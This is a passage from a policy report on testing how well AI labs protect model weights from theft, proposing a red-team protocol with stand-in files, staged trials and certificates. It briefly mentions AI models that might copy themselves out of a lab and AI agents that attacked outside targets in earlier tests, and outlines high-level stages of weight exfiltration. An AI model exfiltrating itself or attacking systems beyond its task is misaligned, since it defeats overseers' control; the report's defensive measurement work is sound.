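A hypothetical red team contract for five testers over 12 weeks provides 60 person-weeks of work and, at an invented price of $250 an hour, costs $600,000. The next table compares this contract with RAND's attackers, counting "several days" as one week, "several weeks" as four weeks, "several months" as three months and "years" as three years. The last column assumes that the testers are as skilled as the attackers, that success comes at a constant rate and that progress is proportional to the number of people.

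| Attackers for level | Person-weeks | Compared with the contract | Upper bound on their success probability if the testers fail once |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 1 | One sixtieth | 5% |
| SL2 | 4 | One fifteenth | 18% |
| SL3, outsiders | 130 | About 2 times | Over 99% |
| SL4 | 5,200 | 87 times | Nearly 100% |
| SL5 | 156,000 | 2,600 times | Nearly 100% |

One such contract can represent the attackers at SL1 and SL2. It costs less than an SL3 group's $1 million budget but provides less than half the group's labour. Even a bound of 50% for SL3 groups would take ten contracts in which every attack was repelled, at a total cost of $6 million.

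Insiders at SL3 need a separate test, in which the team starts with a researcher's account and knowledge.

At SL4, a lab that matched the attackers' budget would not match their capability. Hiring 100 testers for a year at $250 an hour would cost $52 million, about five times RAND's $10 million figure for the attackers' operation. RAND explains that states have often already paid for the tools and access they use, so one more attack costs them much less than it would cost an attacker starting from nothing. For $10 million, the lab would get fewer people than the state has and none of the state's earlier investment.

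A small red-team test can still disprove a claim of SL4 or SL5, because a state could almost certainly repeat anything five unaided testers achieved in 12 weeks.

A test result also applies only to what the testers tried to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They list 44 attack methods, several of which experts considered feasible even for amateurs, including leaks through former employees and the use of exposed passwords. A limit on outgoing data does little to protect an idea that someone can explain in a short conversation. A lab could protect its weights well and still lose the knowledge needed to train a similar model.

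### Work on the top level

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the task force's first version of a standard, concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and hardware. Labs would disconnect their model development network from all outside networks and keep the weights in smaller enclosures within it. Physical limits on bandwidth would prevent theft of the weights even if other defences failed. The draft also treats AI models that might copy themselves out as an insider threat, but leaves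 specific safeguards against them to later versions.

The draft adds requirements to ten families of safeguards in NIST's catalogue, but not to the security assessment family, where NIST lists red team exercises. It doesn't yet make a test result part of the definition of SL5. SL5 labs may still have to run tests, because the draft also calls for them to adopt most safeguards from existing high-security standards.

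No lab can hire 1,000 people for several years to rehearse a full attack, so the case for SL5 will have to rest largely on the design, supported by tests of its parts. A red team could try to exceed the bandwidth limit or enter a building. The draft leaves open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state, and a red team would have much more trouble settling those questions.

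### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* in May 2025, when it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model. Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with similar resources.

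This is close to RAND's SL3 but covers fewer insiders. Among employees, ASL-3 covers only those who neither have nor can request access to the systems that process the weights, while RAND's category includes a senior member of the research team. A red team that started with an ordinary employee's account could test the ASL-3 claim about insiders but not all of RAND's.

Anthropic reports using red team exercises to simulate attacks and find gaps in its controls. It says it will keep using outside penetration testers and red teamers to probe its infrastructure and products for weaknesses that could expose the weights. The report's security chapter doesn't name the testers or say how long they worked, whether they received help or whether they reached the weights. Anthropic also says that outside auditors who reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls made important suggestions, but it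 doesn't describe the suggestions.

A reader therefore can't calculate even a loose bound on the chance of theft. The report is better evidence of effort, since Anthropic added more than 100 controls and had 5.2% of its employees in security and related roles. One control limits the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic calls this control preliminary and doesn't publish the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to copy the weights out. Anthropic also says it isn't claiming total assurance and is still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

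Anthropic's policy requires a particular result from tests for misuse, but not from tests for theft of model weights. For misuse, red-teaming must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model, though the policy doesn't set the hours of testing or a pass mark. For theft, the policy requires plans for audits, including periodic, independent tests by renowned red teamers.

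In a later post on the third version of its scaling policy, Anthropic wrote that implementing ASL-3 had proved feasible and that it had kept improving the safeguards. Being able to put the controls in place does not show how often an attacker would get past them. Anthropic also wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. In 2024, RAND observed that such frameworks tied security to a model's risks but had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures.

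### Rules that require testing

FedRAMP's *CA-8(2) requires Red Team exercises* explains a testing requirement for companies that provide cloud services to US federal agencies. The requirement is relevant to AI labs because RAND's SL4 benchmark includes controls comparable to FedRAMP's High standard, though not certification.

FedRAMP's guidance requires the provider to carry out red team exercises or hire an accredited assessor to do so. The provider must submit a plan describing the scope and method, then a report of the results. An independent assessor must validate and attest to both documents at the first assessment and again each year. The guidance sets no maximum success rate for the red team.

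Version 7.1 of the CIS security controls, an older voluntary standard, comes closer to calling for a measurement. Its *Ensure Results From Penetration Test Are Documented Using Open, Machine-Readable Standards* recommends that organizations devise a score for red team exercises so that they can compare results over time. Each organization chooses its own score, so two labs could not compare theirs, and one lab could compare its own scores only if it kept the difficulty of the test constant.

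## A test protocol for measuring protection of model weights

Labs could compare their protection only if they all measured the same thing in the same way. They could use an upper limit on the chance that a specified attacker steals the weights in one campaign. No AI lab appears to have published such a figure. The protocol described here takes several parts from published sources, but its trial numbers, pass rule and certificate are original to this report.

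Gekker, Steratore and colleagues come closest to proposing a test protocol in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). They interviewed more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked red-team specifications second for cost-effectiveness among possible security projects. The specifications would set out the testers' skills, numbers, time and permitted methods for each category of attacker, along with rules for repairs, retests and pay. The proposal doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum success rate. Three of the paper's twelve authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI labs, and they disclose that Irregular could profit if labs follow the advice.

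### A claim that testers can refute

The protocol starts with the lab's claim that a group of ten experienced professionals would have less than a 10% chance of stealing the weights in one campaign. The group has 12 weeks and $1 million, starts outside the lab, and gets no help from its staff or suppliers. The lab wants to support this claim at 90% confidence.

These attackers match RAND's category for SL3, except that they don't include insiders. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though no lab says so publicly. If that is right, many labs could fail a test at SL3, so a pass would be informative.

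The simplest test is to run full campaigns. By the formula for repelled campaigns, the lab would need to repel 22 in a row to support the claim. SureCloud, a compliance software vendor, puts the price of one threat-led test of a financial firm at £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary penetration tests. At £200,000 each, 22 campaigns would cost £4.4 million, or $22 million if each team spent the attackers' full $1 million. Running them one after another would take five years.

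### Dividing the attack into stages

Leg-ups make a cheaper design possible because they let testers attempt each stage of a theft separately. To steal weights over the network, attackers must get a foothold, reach the systems that hold the weights, and remove a copy undetected. If attackers who reach each stage have less than a 46% chance of completing it, their chance of completing all three is below 0.46³, or 9.7%.

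To support a 46% limit on one stage, the lab could repel six trials of that stage. Testers with a 46% chance of success would fail six times in a row only 2.5% of the time. The errors for the three stages add up to at most 7.4%, so the joint confidence is about 93%. Five trials per stage would give only 86%. The lab would therefore need 18 stage trials instead of 22 full campaigns.

How much testing the stages separately saves depends on the length of the trials. Suppose an attack has three stages, and testers have a 46% chance of completing any one of them in four weeks. A real attacker with 12 weeks can divide them unequally, and might spend one week getting in and nine removing the data. If success comes at a constant rate, such an attacker has a 28% chance of completing the whole attack. Multiplying the three test results gives only 9.7%, because it allows no more than four weeks for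 each stage.

The lab can correct for this by giving every trial the full 12 weeks or by running more short trials. If the breach rate is constant, the overall chance stays below 10% as long as each stage has less than a 31% chance of being breached in a four-week trial. Showing this takes ten repelled trials per stage.

| Design, with every trial repelled | Assumption about time | Team-weeks | Cost at SureCloud's minimum rate |
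|---|---|---|---|
| 22 full campaigns | None | 264 | £4.4 million |
| 18 stage trials of 12 weeks | None | 216 | £3.6 million |
| 30 stage trials of 4 weeks | Success comes at a constant rate | 120 | £2.0 million |
| 18 stage trials of 4 weeks | Attackers never spend more than 4 weeks on a stage | 72 | £1.2 million |

The cheapest design depends on an assumption that attackers can violate. The 30 short trials are a reasonable compromise, and ten teams can run them by spending four weeks on each stage.

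But requiring the lab to repel all 30 would be too strict. If testers complete each stage in 10% of four-week trials at a lab, an attacker's overall chance of success there is only about 0.4%, yet the lab would repel all 30 trials just 4% of the time. A better rule is to count the successes at all three stages together and pass the lab if there are five or fewer. A lab where an attacker's overall chance of success was 10% or more would then pass at most 6.5% of the time, while the well-protected lab would pass 93% of the time.

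A lab where phishing gives attackers a foothold in most trials would fail under this rule, even if its inner defences were excellent. RAND advises labs at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access. Such a lab could therefore give the ten teams a foothold at the start and have them spend six weeks on each of the other two stages. It would then pass only if the teams succeeded in no more than one of the 20 trials.

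### Checking the leg-ups and the multiplication

The calculation is reliable only if a team given a leg-up to a stage does as well as one that got there unaided, and if the stage results can be multiplied.

Multiplying the success rates of the stages can understate the overall chance of success when teams differ in skill. In an extreme case, one team in ten can complete every stage and the others can complete none. Testers then succeed in 10% of trials at each stage, and multiplying across three stages gives an overall chance of 0.1%. The true chance is 10%, because the same team succeeds at every stage. The lab would pass 74% of the time under the five-success rule.

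The protocol therefore needs a second rule, that no team may complete all three stages, with or without leg-ups. This rule also gives a bound that doesn't depend on multiplication. If none of the ten teams completes all three, the chance that a similar team would do so, with four weeks for each stage, is below 21% at 90% confidence. The lab should publish this figure next to the 10%.

Organizers can narrow the differences in skill between teams by admitting only those that break into the same practice network within a fixed time.

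Giving testers a leg-up, such as an employee's laptop, can make an attack easier than a real one because they haven't risked setting off alarms to get it, or harder because they haven't spent weeks learning how the network is arranged. To make the test more realistic, organizers could draw each leg-up at random from the kinds of access that earlier testers and real intruders gained, and include notes like those an intruder would have made. A team that gets in unaided should continue from the access it gained. The organizers can then compare these teams with those that were given access, although with ten teams they will be able to detect only a large difference.

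A lab can test the multiplication more precisely by running AI attackers on a copy of the network. Suppose they complete the three stages in 40%, 50% and 30% of runs when they start from leg-ups, which gives a product of 6%. If they also complete the whole attack in 33 of 300 runs, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 8% to 15%. The product is then clearly too low, and the lab should not use it without a correction.

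Some routes bypass all three stages. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy of the weights can undo an otherwise thorough defence. For example, an attacker who found a copy that a researcher had left on a test server might never need to approach the protected systems. Testers should be free to follow any such route, and a theft by that route should count as completing all three stages. The lab should also search for stray copies before the trials begin.

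### A file worth stealing

Testers should try to steal a stand-in file, to avoid putting the real weights at risk. The file contains random numbers but has the size and name of a real model, and it is stored in the same kind of system under the same permissions and monitoring. Staff should believe it is an ordinary model.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that a weight thief has to move far more data than someone stealing a customer's records, so using a small text file as the stand-in would make the removal stage much too easy. RAND warns that a tenth of the data may be enough for a thief, so removing 100 gigabytes of a one-terabyte stand-in should count as theft.

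A referee can check how much of the file the testers took by asking them for 1,000 fragments from random positions. If they produce about 100 correct ones, they hold roughly a tenth of the file. Filling the file with random numbers prevents them from reconstructing the missing parts from the parts they have.

To remove 100 gigabytes in four weeks, testers have to move about 3.6 gigabytes a day. RAND describes one way to let researchers run their own code near the weights, using a server whose output the lab limits to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, 100 gigabytes would take more than 28 years. Testers can therefore succeed only by bypassing the limit, so the trial tests whether the limit works and applies to every route by which data can leave.

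A team that misses the four-week target may still have removed data fast enough for an attacker with more time. At 1.2 gigabytes a day, for example, a team would miss the target, but an attacker with 12 weeks for removal alone would reach it. The report should therefore give the highest daily rate that each team sustained undetected.

The stand-in must not serve as a trap, because if it had an alarm that the real weights lack, the lab would be measuring the alarm instead of the protection of the real weights. RAND's SL3 list includes such traps, which are fake weights that raise an alarm whenever anyone opens them, although many of the experts RAND interviewed doubt that they work. Testers who reach the real weights should stop and tell the referee, who gives them the same access to the stand-in.

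### Teams, pay and records

Lardieri and colleagues found that teams of 9 to 14 testers worked best on the defence programmes they studied, so a team of ten would suit the work and also match the named attackers. The ten teams should come from different companies, and organizers should start them on different approaches, such as email, exposed servers or suppliers' software. Gekker and colleagues also want a mechanism that ensures varied attacks.

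Testers on a flat fee have little reason to try a difficult attack. Suppose a team could spend £50,000 of its own money on a custom tool that would raise its chance of success from 20% to 30%. The team would profit on average only if the bonus for success were more than £500,000. A bonus that large would cost the lab little if its defences were good, because testers would seldom earn it.

The lab also shouldn't save money when testers fail. It could pay the whole bonus fund to an outside organizer in advance, who could hold any unspent money for the next series. Smaller payments for partial results, such as a week inside the network without detection, would keep teams working after they could no longer win the main prize. The contract has to forbid teams from sharing the bonus with the lab's employees, who could otherwise earn more by helping the testers than by doing their jobs properly.

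Before the first trial, the organizer registers the teams, the definition of success at each stage, the pass rule and the permitted reasons for stopping a trial. The organizer keeps the trial dates sealed and varies them within long periods. If the lab stops a trial, the trial counts as a success for the testers unless the organizer finds that the lab's decision was unrelated to their progress.

A precise specification should lead different people to run much the same test. Lardieri and colleagues call a test process rigorous if two teams given the same requirements and system would design similar test programmes. The organizer could check this with little effort by asking two groups to plan a test series from the same specification and comparing their plans before testing begins.

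The lab shouldn't have to leave a dangerous fault open until the series ends. Gekker and colleagues, for example, suggest repairing urgent faults within two weeks and high-priority ones within four. The lab can repair a fault between trials as long as the success that revealed it stays in the count. If repairs only make attacks harder, the earlier trials overstate the present danger, so the bound remains valid.

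Starting the count again after each repair would be a mistake. If a lab's repairs made no difference and an attacker had a 10% chance of success, the lab would pass any one series about 6.5% of the time. If it could run five series and report the best, it would pass 29% of the time.

Other changes can make attacks easier, so a new data centre, a new login system or a new way for researchers to use the weights should trigger fresh trials of the stages it affects.

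Running three teams at a time would fit the series into 48 weeks. Defenders who catch one team may be more alert to the rest, so the organizer should record the detection dates to let readers see whether later teams did worse.

### AI attackers for volume

The lab can have AI agents attack a copy of its network every month. Two hundred runs would cost about $34,000 at $168 a run, the figure reported for one model on AISI's hardened range. Testing on a copy is safer than testing on the live network because AI agents have attacked outside targets in earlier tests.

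Cheap runs don't make the agents equivalent to ten skilled people, so the lab has to test both on the same copy to find out how they compare. Suppose the agents reach the stand-in's storage in 6 of 200 runs and human teams reach it in 3 of 10. The agents' 3% success rate would be far too low as an estimate of the danger from the human teams, which succeeded 30% of the time.

A change in the agents' results is still a useful warning. If they succeed in 24 of 200 runs after a software update, the rise is much larger than chance would normally produce, and the lab should bring human testers back. When a new model appears, the lab should also repeat the runs with the old one. If only the new model does better, attackers have improved, but if both do better, the network has probably become weaker. Human teams need to repeat their comparison with the agents from time to time, because the relation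 between the two success rates may change with every generation of models.

### What has to come from judgement

The named attackers have no help from inside the lab or its suppliers, but real attackers may. States also have other means that a test team can't reproduce. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial service can fully simulate the most capable states. They suggest giving testers employee credentials, physical access, knowledge of the system's design, and the kind of network access an attacker could get through an unknown software flaw.

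This is a good way to measure what happens after a defence fails. It doesn't measure how often the defence fails.

| Route | What a test can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited employee | How far the employee's access leads | The chance of recruiting someone suitable |
| Compromised hardware supplier | Whether defenders notice a device that the testers altered | The chance of a compromise, and whether anyone would notice a better-hidden one |
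| Flaw known only to a state | How far an attacker gets once one layer has failed | Which flaws the state holds, and how many layers they open |

Suppose six teams start with a researcher's login and all fail to remove the stand-in. At 90% confidence, an attacker with that login has less than a 32% chance of success. To estimate the risk from the whole route, the lab multiplies this bound by the chance that the attacker recruits a researcher. If one expert puts that chance at 5% and another at 30%, the chance of theft by this route is at most 1.6% or 9.6%, respectively.

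RAND's scores for methods of attack could serve as a rough starting point, since each represents a range of probabilities. Bribery scores 4 for the most capable attackers in the SL3 category, meaning a single operation has a 60% to 80% chance of success. At 80%, the contribution could be as high as 25%. But these scores assume SL1 protection, so a lab that vets its researchers might reasonably use a lower figure. Combining the two numbers into one published bound would hide the fact that the measured 32% is the same in every version and almost all the disagreement concerns the chance of recruitment.

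The experts' estimates should also appear individually, because an average can hide disagreements like those among RAND's interviewees about states.

Design review can support some claims that trials can't. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a component obeys a rule, and Gekker and colleagues propose such proofs for limits on outgoing data. A proof covers every input to the component, whereas 30 trials cover only what the testers tried. The proof still assumes that the component was described correctly and built as described, so reviewers should list these assumptions and testers should try to break them.

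For SL4 and SL5 as a whole, even this combination gives no measured success probability, so a single percentage for protection against a top-priority state operation would be mostly opinion. A state may use a method that neither the testers nor the reviewers have imagined. RAND notes that most highly capable intruders remain undiscovered for years, so records of known attacks also underestimate what states can do.

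Governments could narrow the gap. Gekker and colleagues argue that government red teams with access to intelligence could assess labs better than commercial ones. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes regular government-led exercises at leading AI companies, modelled on Eligible Receiver 97. In that exercise, a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to attack US military networks and simulate attacks on infrastructure. The proposal concerns tampering with AI systems, not theft, but the same teams could try to remove a stand-in file. Their results would be more relevant to states, but a government would probably keep the details secret, so outsiders would have to trust its summary.

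### The certificate

If the lab passes, the organizer could issue a certificate like this one, for an imaginary lab:

> Between January and December 2027, ten independent teams tried to steal a stand-in file for Example Lab's model weights. They made 30 attempts, each lasting four weeks and covering one of the theft's three stages. Three attempts succeeded, and no team completed all three stages. At 90% confidence, a team of ten experienced attackers with 12 weeks and $1 million, starting outside the lab and without help from the lab's staff or suppliers, has less than a 10% chance of stealing the weights in one campaign. This bound assumes that the chances of completing each stage can be multiplied together and that attackers succeed at a constant rate over time. Without multiplication, the bound is 21% for attackers who spend four weeks on each stage. Neither bound covers recruited or coerced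 employees, compromised hardware, flaws known only to states, imitation of the model through its public interface, or theft of research ideas. The certificate expires on 30 June 2028, or earlier if the lab makes a major change to the systems that protect the weights or if AI attackers' monthly success rate doubles.

The protocol has to exclude research ideas because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that they generally can't be isolated as a single digital object. They exist in code, documents and people's heads, so no stand-in file can represent them. Imitation through the public interface is also a different kind of theft, because the attacker trains a new model on the original model's answers without accessing the weights.

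The six-month expiry date is a judgement: it is short for such an expensive series, but the AI tools available to attackers can change considerably in that time. A lab could keep the certificate current by replacing the oldest trials with new ones throughout the year instead of repeating the whole series.

### Cost, secrecy and misuse

The series would cost at least two million pounds, because SureCloud's price is for financial firms and the elite testers a lab needs may charge more. If each of the ten teams had the named attackers' full budget, the series would cost $10 million, plus bonuses and the lab's own staff time. RAND cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, so $10 million is about 5% of the cost of training that model. A leading lab could afford this, but a small one might not be able to.

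Finding enough skilled testers may be harder than finding the money. A series needs 100 testers for 12 weeks each, and several labs might want them in the same year. Labs could begin with the removal stage, where the stand-in file and the limits on outgoing data make the results easiest to interpret. Ten four-week trials of that stage would cost about £670,000 at SureCloud's rate. If the lab repelled all ten, it could claim that such a team has less than a 21% chance of removing the weights within four weeks of reaching them. This claim is narrower than the one in the certificate, but it doesn't require any multiplication.

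A lab, like a bank, can publish its overall result while keeping the details secret. The ECB asks banks for a summary that senior managers and authorities can read without learning the technical details of any weakness. The summary must explain which systems the test left out and why, and should mention strong defences that the testers couldn't get past. A lab could give a similar summary to its regulator and publish only the certificate.

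Publishing only certificates would still hide failures, so the organizer should also announce how many test series each lab has started, finished and abandoned. The announcement should come after a delay that gives the lab time to make repairs.

A lab could also arrange an easy test. Gekker and colleagues warn that vague specifications would let organizations give an exercise too few resources and still claim to comply. Having the organizer select the teams and approve the scope and every restriction removes most of these opportunities. The organizer must also be independent, because a company that wants to be hired again has a reason to issue certificates. A regulator could assign organizers to labs, or a levy on all the labs could pay for them.

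Even an accurate certificate can create too much confidence, because its 10% limit applies to only one campaign. If three groups like the named attackers try independently in a year, each with a 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 27%. The trials can't be used to estimate how many groups will try.

Gekker and colleagues call for research on whether organizations that do well in security assessments have fewer incidents, and on whether different assessors reach the same result. Nobody has yet shown a link to fewer incidents for tests like these, but labs could check the agreement between assessors within a year or two. Two organizers could each run a series of tests at the same lab, with different teams and without seeing each other's results. If one series produced two successes and the other twelve, the lab should not publish either bound until someone has explained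 the difference.
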